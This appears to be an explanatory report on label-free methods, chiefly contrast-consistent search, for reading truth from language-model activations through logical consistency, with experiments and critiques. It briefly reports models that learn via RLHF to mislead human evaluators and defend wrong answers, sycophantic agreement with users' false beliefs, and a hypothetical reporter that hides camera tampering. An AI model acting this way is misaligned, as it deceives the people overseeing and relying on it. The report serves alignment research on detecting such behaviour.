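# Using logical relations between claims to find and train truthful answers in language models

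## How logical relations between claims can stand in for labels

Large language models learn to predict text and use the same skill to answer questions, but some of their answers are false. Developers usually correct this with labels. People mark answers as right or wrong, or pick the better of two, and further training moves the model toward the answers they preferred. Labels are expensive, and on hard enough questions people get them wrong. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been trying out another signal, which is whether a model's answers are logically consistent with one another. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and whatever follows from it is also true. Anyone can check a model's answers against these relations without knowing which answers are right.

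Language models can give answers that violate these logical relations. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism. Macaw, an older question-answering model, agreed that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, then denied that a magpie has wings. If "a bird has wings" means that all birds do, someone who knows nothing about birds can tell that each set of answers contains at least one error.

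### Claims and constraints

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. A truth assignment is a choice of true or false for every claim in a set, so a set of n claims has 2ⁿ of them. Four logical relations come up again and again:

- Negation: of a claim and its negation, exactly one is true.
- Entailment: if p entails q and p is true, then q is true. If p is false, q may be either.
- Conjunction: "p and q" is true when both parts are true, and false otherwise.
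- Mutual exclusion: at most one of the claims is true. "A poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a cat" exclude each other, but unlike a claim and its negation they could both be false.

When a method enforces or rewards such a relation, the relation is a constraint. A truth assignment that breaks no constraint is consistent.

The claim "a poodle is not a dog" negates "a poodle is a dog", which entails "a poodle is an animal". There are eight ways to label these three claims true or false.

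| A poodle is a dog | A poodle is not a dog | A poodle is an animal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | breaks negation |
| true | true | false | breaks negation and entailment |
| true | false | true | consistent |
| true | false | false | breaks entailment |
| false | true | true | consistent |
| false | true | false | consistent |
| false | false | true | breaks negation |
| false | false | false | breaks negation |

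Logic rules out five of the eight ways to label these claims true or false. In the three that remain, a poodle is a dog and therefore an animal, an animal but not a dog, or not an animal at all. Only the first is correct, but logic does not favor it over the other two. Adding more claims about poodles would not fix this, because logical relations hold whatever the facts are and so cannot by themselves identify the facts.

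Consistency alone can't show which claims are true in a set made up only of claims and their negations, because swapping true and false throughout any consistent assignment produces another consistent one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, pointed out that conjunctions can resolve this ambiguity. If two claims have opposite truth values, their conjunction must be false, whichever of them is true. So when a method has sorted claims into two unnamed groups, the group that contains such conjunctions is the false one.

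Logic can rule out inconsistent answers, but to choose among the consistent ones, all these methods rely on what the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text. Suppose a model gives "a poodle is a dog" a probability of 0.7, "a poodle is not a dog" 0.6, and "a poodle is an animal" 0.9. If we judge each claim separately, the model affirms all three and contradicts itself. We can instead score each consistent assignment of true and false by multiplying the probabilities of its values, using one minus the model's probability for any claim marked false. Dog and animal gets 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.252, animal but not dog gets 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162, and neither gets 0.018. Choosing the highest score removes the contradiction and gives the true assignment.

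But if the model's first two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, the scores of the top two become 0.108 and 0.378. The same procedure then concludes that the poodle is an animal but not a dog, which is consistent but false. The constraints amplify whichever way the model already leans. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes this by treating the pretrained model as the prior, the starting estimate of which behaviors are likely. In its account, self-improvement succeeds when that prior is a good approximation to the process that generated the data.

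### Reading a belief from answers and from activations

A method has to obtain a model's verdicts on several claims before it can compare them. This report calls each verdict a model belief, without implying anything about minds. There are two common ways to obtain one.

An answer-based belief comes from the model's output. For example, the researcher asks "Is a poodle a dog?" and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) score a claim by the difference between the two log probabilities.

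An activation-based belief is read from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text, thousands of them at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula is p = σ(θ·φ + b), where φ is the list of activations, θ the weights, b the constant and σ the sigmoid function, which does the conversion. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, with true claims toward one end and false claims toward the other. Fitting a probe leaves the model itself unchanged but usually requires labeled claims. Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It uses contrast pairs (the same question completed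 once with "yes" and once with "no") and looks for a direction that gives one half of each pair a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

The two readings can disagree because the words a model produces depend on more than whether a claim is true, and the prompt is one influence. When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, the answer accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is suggestive but limited. The prefix had little effect on most of the six models they tested, and correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect to wrong ones, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the prompt rather than its falsehood.

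*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison. It measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. It scored up to a thousand sampled answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, once with the model's output probabilities and once with a linear probe. The probe ranked answers better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in a thousand tries. Unlike the output probabilities, the probe was trained on labeled questions, which may explain some of the gap.

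In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested how much a probe of a model's activations adds to what its output already shows. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half had been made invalid by one change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, but a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 (the chance that a random valid item scores above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing). Most of this information was also in the output. The margin by which the model preferred YES to NO was always positive, but it was generally larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. Moving the cutoff from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did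 about as well. In the 8B model of the same family, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008.

This means that a wrong "yes" is poor evidence that a model lacks the right answer, and that anyone who claims to have found hidden knowledge with a probe should first check the output probabilities. A misplaced cutoff cannot explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because that paper's measure counts only rankings.

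Probes also pick up signals other than truth, and what they detect depends on the claims used to fit them. In the same experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a probe given the conclusions without any premises still reached 0.82, so much of the signal came from how plausible the sentence was rather than whether it followed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes on one kind of truth and tested them on others. Probes carried over well among definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. They failed almost entirely, with an AUC near 0.55, when the model had switched from its original answer to match the stated opinion of a user who claimed expertise. A probe fitted on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the information was present in the model, but a probe fitted on ordinary facts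 had learned a direction that missed it.

### Why do without labels

The case for a label-free signal is that human ratings are unreliable when people can't properly check the answers. Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the language model toward answers with a high predicted rating, which serves as its reward. RLHF therefore rewards convincing answers, which are reliably correct only if people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

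In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions about passages of some 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argue for its answers. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After RLHF, they approved more answers, but correctness barely changed. Under one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Patient experts would have done better, but much real labeling is also hurried. The model had also learned to defend wrong answers with consistent but untruthful arguments, which is a reason for caution in treating consistency as a sign of truth.

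Ratings can also teach a model to repeat a person's own mistake back to them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. When a user states a false belief, a reply can agree with it or correct it. Optimizing against the reward makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones, using an average that gives extra weight to the highest rewards. To see how often this condition holds, they generated 64 replies of each kind per prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they drew many replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. They suggest that raters may favor agreement because it feels more supportive or because the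 raters share the misconception. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

The best-known statement of the underlying problem, which predates these measurements, is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The problem of getting that information out of the predictor is called eliciting latent knowledge, after the report.

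A reporter is an additional part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. It can be trained on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, but two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the scene into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answers on simple scenes, so correct labels fit them equally well. If the labelers make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake. On a scene with tampering that no person could detect, the translator would answer that the diamond is gone and the simulator would answer that it is safe. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

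Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "knowledge" in their report. They use informal criteria, such as that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question and helps the model perform well because it tracks that fact. They leave the final judgment to humans because they think the failures they discuss are clear enough without a definition.

In the idealized version of the problem, logical constraints alone can't tell the two reporters apart, because both give coherent probabilities, meaning probabilities that could all come from one distribution. The simulator's are coherent because it answers every question from a single human picture of the scene. Research on logical consistency has mostly been more practical. Burns and colleagues present their work as an empirical counterpart to the worst-case problem, and they bet that few features inside a language model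 obey the logic of truth as well as truth itself does. What some person believes could be one of those few features, which is a problem for their approach.

### Where the signal acts

Methods use logical constraints in three ways. Some use them to find a model's beliefs. Contrast-consistent search fits a probe to satisfy the constraints, and internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels that obey simple logical rules and that the model can predict from one another. Other methods repair the model's answers. BeliefBank, a 2021 system that Cheng and colleagues describe, stores a model's answers in a memory and uses a constraint solver to flip those that conflict with the rest. A third approach changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for example by penalizing inconsistent answers during fine-tuning.

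One method can use logical relations at more than one point. A large-scale version of ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has the model label a set of examples, resolves the inconsistencies among the labels, trains the model on the result, and repeats. Where a method uses these relations affects how much harm an error does. A researcher can discard a probe that found the wrong feature, and a bad repair leaves the model unchanged. Training on labels that are consistent but false changes the model itself, and in a loop like this one it also affects the next round of labels.

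## Contrast-consistent search: finding a truth direction from yes/no pairs

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on negation alone. Changing the answer attached to a question from yes to no must flip the truth of the text, but should flip few other features of the model's activations in the same way.

### The method step by step

Burns and colleagues first build contrast pairs. They turn the question "Are cats mammals?" into one text that ends in "Yes", called x⁺, and another that ends in "No", called x⁻. Other opposite answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a question about a movie review. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, and nobody has to know which.

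The model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token of each, usually in the last layer. The two lists of numbers, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), differ because the texts end in different words and because only one of them is true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the difference in wording is more prominent. A probe could use this difference instead of truth. If it gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No", it would be perfectly consistent and confident, but it would answer yes to every question.

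To prevent this shortcut, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation starts at 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and −5 for texts ending in "No", then increases by 1 if the text is true and decreases by 1 if it is false. For the two questions below, the average is 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5 for the "No" texts.

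| Text | Truth | Activation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | true | 6 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | false | −6 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | false | 4 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? No | true | −4 | 1 |

Only the truth of the text remains in this example because half of the correct answers are yes. If nine in ten were, the averages would be 5.8 and −5.8, and a true "Yes" would be at 0.2, where a little noise could hide it. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in all their training sets, and shows that an imbalance can make CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs do worse. Balancing a dataset requires labels, so someone with unlabeled questions could not be sure that the correct answers were balanced.

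The next step is to fit the probe, p = σ(θ·φ + b), to the normalized activations. For each pair, the training loss has two terms:

- Consistency: (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))². This is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. It penalizes a probe that calls both texts true or both false.
- Confidence: min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))². This is zero when at least one of the texts gets a probability of zero. Without it, a probe could give 0.5 to everything and be perfectly consistent.

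CCS adds the two terms and averages the sum over all pairs. To answer a question, it relies on the fact that p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) both estimate the probability that the answer is yes, so it averages them and answers yes if the result exceeds 0.5.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
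| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows why the confidence term is not enough by itself, since a probe that called every text false would satisfy it completely. The term also favors low probabilities. A constant guess of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.20, while a constant guess of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.40, though neither guess depends on the question. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) calls this an unmotivated downward bias and removes it with a symmetric confidence term, which also counts a probability near 1 as confident.

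Fitting the probe takes little compute because the language model stays fixed. Burns and colleagues start from ten random directions, adjust each one to reduce the loss, and keep the probe with the lowest loss. So far, the method has used correct answers only to balance the data.

### Which end is true

The first two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite verdicts. Exchanging p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) leaves both terms of the loss unchanged, so for each probe that assigns high probability to true texts, there is another with the same loss that assigns high probability to false texts. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group has the answer yes.

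Burns and colleagues settled this with labels, scoring the probe on the test set under both readings and reporting the higher accuracy. Conjunctions can in principle settle it without labels, and *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) put that idea into practice.

Choosing between two readings uses only one bit of information, but it means the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. The baseline, the model's own answers, could score lower than that. In January 2024, a reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, called the 50% floor an unfair advantage. Based on collaborators' findings, the reviewer thought a fairer comparison would noticeably lower the headline numbers but leave the results broadly intact.

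### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models that were public by 2022, all small and weak by 2026 standards. RoBERTa and DeBERTa only encode text, GPT-J predicts the next token as today's chatbots do, and T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The questions came from ten standard datasets and covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of articles, whether one sentence follows from another, how a story continues, what a passage says and how everyday objects work. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, except one with 500. The researchers used about nine prompt wordings per dataset, fitted probes on 60% of the examples and tested them on the rest.

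The researchers mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot answers, which a model gives without seeing any worked examples. The models often favored one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers also calculated a calibrated version, which moves the cutoff until half the answers fall on each side. As a ceiling, they trained an ordinary probe with labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and prompts.

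| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's own answers were right 90.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the CCS probe.

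On average, CCS scored four percentage points higher than the calibrated answers and about eight points higher than the raw ones, which scored 62.8%. T5 alone accounts for more than half of the four-point gain. The gap between CCS and the labeled probe is three times as large as that gain, so the activations held a good deal of usable information that CCS did not find.

CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers. This may be partly because each probe trained on all the wordings for a dataset together, while the zero-shot method handled each wording separately.

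Burns and colleagues also tested whether the probe merely copies the model's output or learns quirks of one dataset. Probes fitted on one dataset often did about as well on the others, even when the answer words changed from "positive" and "negative" to "yes" and "no". Probes fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than probes fitted and tested on the same dataset. In a separate test, they put the answer word in the middle of the prompt, so that DeBERTa's output at the final token should carry little information about it. This test used a version of DeBERTa without the extra fine-tuning it had for the main comparison. CCS classified the reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the best method they found that used the model's outputs.

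The test with absurdly wrong answers in the prompt is harder to interpret. The probe that stayed accurate despite this prefix was fitted to UnifiedQA's encoder. When the researchers fitted CCS to the decoder, which is closer to the output, the prefix reduced its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. On movie reviews, the prefix also made "positive" and "negative" less probable relative to irrelevant words, including many numbers, apparently because several of the absurd answers were numbers. The prefix therefore seems more likely to have disrupted the model's predictions in general than to have made it give wrong answers while still representing the right ones.

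Mallen and Belrose (2023) later built a more direct test by training models to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Middle-layer probes fitted in the truthful contexts, with or without labels, also worked well in the untruthful ones. This is better evidence that the right answer can still be read from the activations when the output is wrong, although these models had been trained to answer wrongly in particular contexts.

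In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, Collin Burns (2022), the paper's first author, writes that the paper does not show that current models have beliefs in any deep sense, that CCS can separate what a model believes from what a person would say, or that CCS can catch a model that is actively deceptive. He adds that CCS still sometimes performs at chance. He was surprised that anyone could sort examples into true and false from unlabeled activations at all, since he had not been sure that beating random guessing was possible.

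### Do the pairs or the loss do the work?

CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss that enforces consistency under negation. Burns and colleagues also tested simpler methods that use the same pairs without the loss, and these did almost as well. In the paper's introduction, however, they attribute much of CCS's success to the logic of truth.

One of them uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For each question, it subtracts the normalized activations of x⁻ from those of x⁺. It then applies PCA to these differences and sorts the questions by whether their differences fall above or below zero along the top direction. In the example about cats, the difference is 2 when the answer is yes and −2 when it is no. The two texts differ only in their last word, and normalization has removed most of that word's effect, so truth should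 account for most of the remaining variation.

PCA reached an average accuracy of 69.2%. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, reached 69.8%, and CCS reached 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2023 observation by Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, that the two simpler methods are 97–98% as effective as CCS. This suggests that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the pairs and very little from the loss. These percentages somewhat overstate how close the simpler methods come, because guessing already gives 50%. Counting only the accuracy above chance, PCA achieves 91% of what CCS does. The gap also varied by model, with CCS nearly five points ahead on T5 but PCA ahead on RoBERTa. The comparison is slightly uneven because CCS can shift its cutoff through the constant b, while PCA always cuts at zero.

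Farquhar and colleagues ran their own comparison of CCS, PCA and k-means, a simple clustering method, on three datasets. They used two versions of T5 and the much larger Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. PCA and k-means performed well on Chinchilla and varied less than CCS from one random start to the next. In every case, CCS and PCA also agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were unrelated. For example, two methods that are each right 80% of the time and have unrelated errors would agree on 68% of yes/no questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring consistency entirely, so they take this agreement as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect.

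But PCA on contrast pairs doesn't really ignore consistency. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, repeat a decomposition by Nora Belrose and colleagues that makes this visible. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the positions of the two texts along some direction. PCA chooses the direction that maximizes

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻).

The two variances are large when texts are far from the middle, which is roughly what the confidence term rewards. The covariance term adds to the total when the two halves of a pair are on opposite sides, which is roughly what the consistency term rewards. So the near-tie shows that a special loss adds little once we have the pairs and subtract one half from the other. Negation may still matter, because it is built into the pairs and the subtraction.

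### Random probes and the many good directions

Burns was surprised to beat chance, which he assumed was 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, checked this assumption by measuring the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labeled probe reached at least 90%. On some of the easier datasets, random probes averaged 75%. Each probe was scored on the better of its two readings, but that can't explain a figure this high, since coin flips on 400 test questions would average about 52% under the same rule. Evidently the difference between true and false texts was spread so widely through the activations that a random direction often picked it up.

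Replying in the comments, Burns agreed that future work should use random probes as a baseline, but doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets. He also objected to calling the improvement modest, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%.

Roger then tested whether CCS finds one special direction. He fitted twenty probes in turn, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. For UnifiedQA on all the datasets combined, it fell from 92% to 91% when he excluded the first direction. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that it could be hard to work out which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

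Burns disagreed with that conclusion, and he seems to have the better argument on this point. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will separate them, and probes at right angles to one another can still give the same answers. The probes would have to disagree about the answers to count against Burns, and Roger's experiment did not look for such probes. Another of Roger's results fits Burns's reading. When Roger removed the single direction that runs from the average false text to the average true one, both CCS and labeled probes dropped to about 50%. Burns took this as a hint that there is functionally just one truth-like feature. Commenters pointed out that artificial data unrelated to language models can behave in the same way, so the results may reflect geometry more than how language models represent truth.

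Roger's measurements of the loss are more damaging to the idea that consistency explains the method's success. The best constant guess is 0.4, with a loss of 0.20, as in the table above. CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on test questions, because they had overfitted and often called both halves of a pair true or both false with great confidence. Their verdicts could still be right. If a probe gives x⁺ 0.95 and x⁻ 0.7, it contradicts itself and has a loss of about 0.91, but the average of 0.95 and 1 − 0.7 is 0.625, so the answer is yes. The original paper's chart of confident, well-separated verdicts turned out to show training data, and Burns acknowledged the omission. He added that he thinks of CCS as a way of clustering questions, so the questions of interest can be part of the training set, and that he cares more about accuracy than about loss. That is a fair defense of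 the method's usefulness, but it also implies that a probe can be accurate on questions where its answers contradict each other.

### When the consistency term matters

The most informative test of the ingredients is to remove them one at a time. Schouten and Bloem did this on Llama-2-7b, using the symmetric confidence term and five datasets on which the full method works well.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
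|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The figures are average accuracies in percent over thirty random starts. The term that expresses the logical relation is nearly useless alone, and the term that Burns and colleagues added to rule out a trivial solution accounts for almost all of the performance. The result is more striking because the symmetric confidence term contains no logic, giving the same loss when both halves of a pair get 0.99 as when one gets 0.99 and the other 0.01.

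Schouten and Bloem first checked whether the consistency term fails only because the probe shrinks to the trivial answer of 0.5. They fixed the length of the weight vector and removed the directions along which the training data doesn't vary, but neither change helped. They attribute this to activations barely varying along many of the remaining directions. A probe pointing along one of these gives every text about 0.5, so the probabilities in each pair add up to about one even though the probe doesn't distinguish between the two answers. The confidence term favors extreme probabilities, which pulls the probe toward directions with a lot of variation, and in contrast pairs the direction with the most variation is often truth.

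PCA often does as well as CCS, but not always, and the consistency requirement is useful in the cases where PCA falls short. Schouten and Bloem ran the same comparison on the activations at the answer word and at the period that follows it. PCA kept up with CCS on most datasets at the answer word, but its performance collapsed on three of the nine at the period.

| Dataset, read at the period | CCS (median) | PCA, top component | PCA, best of the next four |
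|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 94 |
| Cities and countries | 98 | 51 | 97 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 |

The information was along the second or fourth principal component rather than the first. PCA can't identify which component to use without labels, whereas CCS found the information with the help of its consistency term. Emmons's point therefore holds for the setting that Burns and colleagues studied, in which the probe reads the answer word and truth dominates the differences, but not for every position in the text. Position had already affected CCS in Roger's experiments, where adding "That's right!" after the answer made it perform much worse on the last layer of GPT-J. Reading the activations eight layers earlier reduced this effect.

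Neither ingredient makes CCS reliable on harder material. Schouten and Bloem's probes stayed close to chance on two of the nine datasets, which test causal reasoning and whether one text implies another. On a third, accuracy at the answer word ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the random start. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, CCS reached 67% on the math benchmark GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 53% on Alpaca, which asks which of two replies is more helpful. These scores overstate how well CCS works without labels, because the researchers used labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two readings.

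The confidence term is a crude way to avoid directions with little variation, because it favors high variance even when truth is a faint signal. Schouten and Bloem argue that a search should instead look for directions in which the two halves of a pair cancel out relative to how much the activations vary along that direction, and they turn this condition into an eigenproblem.

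## Reformulations of the search and relations beyond negation

CCS turns activations into probabilities and scores those probabilities, but its yes-or-no answer depends only on whether p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). Because the sigmoid always rises with its input, the answer is yes exactly when θ·(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)) is above zero. The constant b cancels out, so CCS separates yes from no at zero, as PCA does. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) started from this observation in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* and looked for the quantity that CCS optimizes in practice.

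They also advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident outputs but was right 52% of the time, while a probe on the decoder gave outputs clustered around 0.5 and was right 98% of the time.

### Comparing optimization targets

Take a direction of length one, and let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along it. Fry and colleagues compute two averages over all pairs. The average of (s⁺ − s⁻)², which they write σ_d², is large when the halves are far apart. The average of (s⁺ + s⁻)², written σ_m², is small when the halves cancel, as 2 and −2 do. Their midpoint-displacement loss combines the two:

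L = w σ_m² − (1 − w) σ_d²

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0, the loss depends only on the distance between the halves and reduces to PCA on the differences.

They first chose w to bring the resulting direction as close as possible to the ones CCS finds. The best value was at least 0.9 for every model and dataset, so CCS acts like a search that puts at least nine times as much weight on making the halves cancel as on pushing them apart. The match was good but not exact. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.63 between the new directions and those of CCS. It averaged only 0.17 between the directions of PCA and CCS, even though the two methods can reach similar accuracy. Even CCS probes from different random starts averaged only 0.78 with one another.

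Fry and colleagues next used labels to choose the w that gave the best accuracy. Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, the new loss reached 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA, but this improvement can't be had without labels. Three of the twenty combinations of dataset and activations account for about four fifths of the gain over CCS, and in all three the chosen w was 0, which is PCA. PCA did worse than CCS in other combinations. On Amazon reviews, with activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, it reached 77% while CCS reached 94%.

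### The search as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem scores a direction by how well the two halves of each pair cancel along it, relative to how much the activations vary along it.

Let X⁺ be the matrix of normalized activations for the "Yes" texts, with one row per question, and X⁻ the matching matrix for the "No" texts. Stacking them gives X. Schouten and Bloem define two more matrices:

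- The commonality matrix, C = X⁺ + X⁻. Whatever the two halves share adds up here, and whatever sets them apart cancels.
- The displacement matrix, D = X⁺ − X⁻, in which the shared part cancels instead.

An eigenproblem asks for the directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue λ. Schouten and Bloem write relative consistency as an eigenproblem in two ways, one using a difference and the other a ratio:

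(CᵀC − XᵀX) v = λv

CᵀC v = λ XᵀX v

In both forms, the best candidate for truth is the direction v with the smallest eigenvalue. Along a given direction, the difference form is the sum of (s⁺ + s⁻)² over all pairs minus the sum of s⁺² + s⁻², or twice the sum of s⁺s⁻. The ratio form divides the first sum by the second. Here are three directions in a made-up example with two pairs.

| Direction | First pair (s⁺, s⁻) | Second pair (s⁺, s⁻) | Difference | Ratio |
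|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contrast | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | −16 | 0 |
| Faint contrast | 0.1, −0.1 | −0.1, 0.1 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Topic of the question | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 16 | 2 |

If the halves are unrelated, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. The ratio does not depend on the size of a contrast, while the difference still favors large ones.

PCA on the differences maximizes the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, while the difference form keeps only the covariance. The loss of Fry and colleagues reduces to the difference form at w = ½, because σ_m² − σ_d² is four times the average of s⁺s⁻. The eigenproblem therefore fixes w without labels, whereas Fry and colleagues had to tune it.

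Schouten and Bloem had hoped to use C to find the best direction for classifying statements and D to find a different direction, along which pushing activations would turn a false statement into a true one. But DᵀD − XᵀX = −(CᵀC − XᵀX), so both matrices give the same directions in the opposite order.

CCS starts from a random direction and improves it in small steps, so different starts can produce different final directions. An eigenproblem needs no random start because linear algebra solves it directly, and the same activations always give the same answer up to sign. If v is a solution, so is −v, and someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true".

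The table compares accuracy in percent on Llama-2-7b with thirty random starts of CCS.

| Dataset and position | CCS, lowest to highest | CCS, median | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, period | 92–92 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Cities and countries, period | 98–99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| IMDB reviews, answer word | 86–88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank, period | 48–94 | 93 | 89 | 90 |
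| SNLI, answer word | 49–90 | 86 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer word | 51–68 | 55 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, period | 45–68 | 57 | 58 | 56 |

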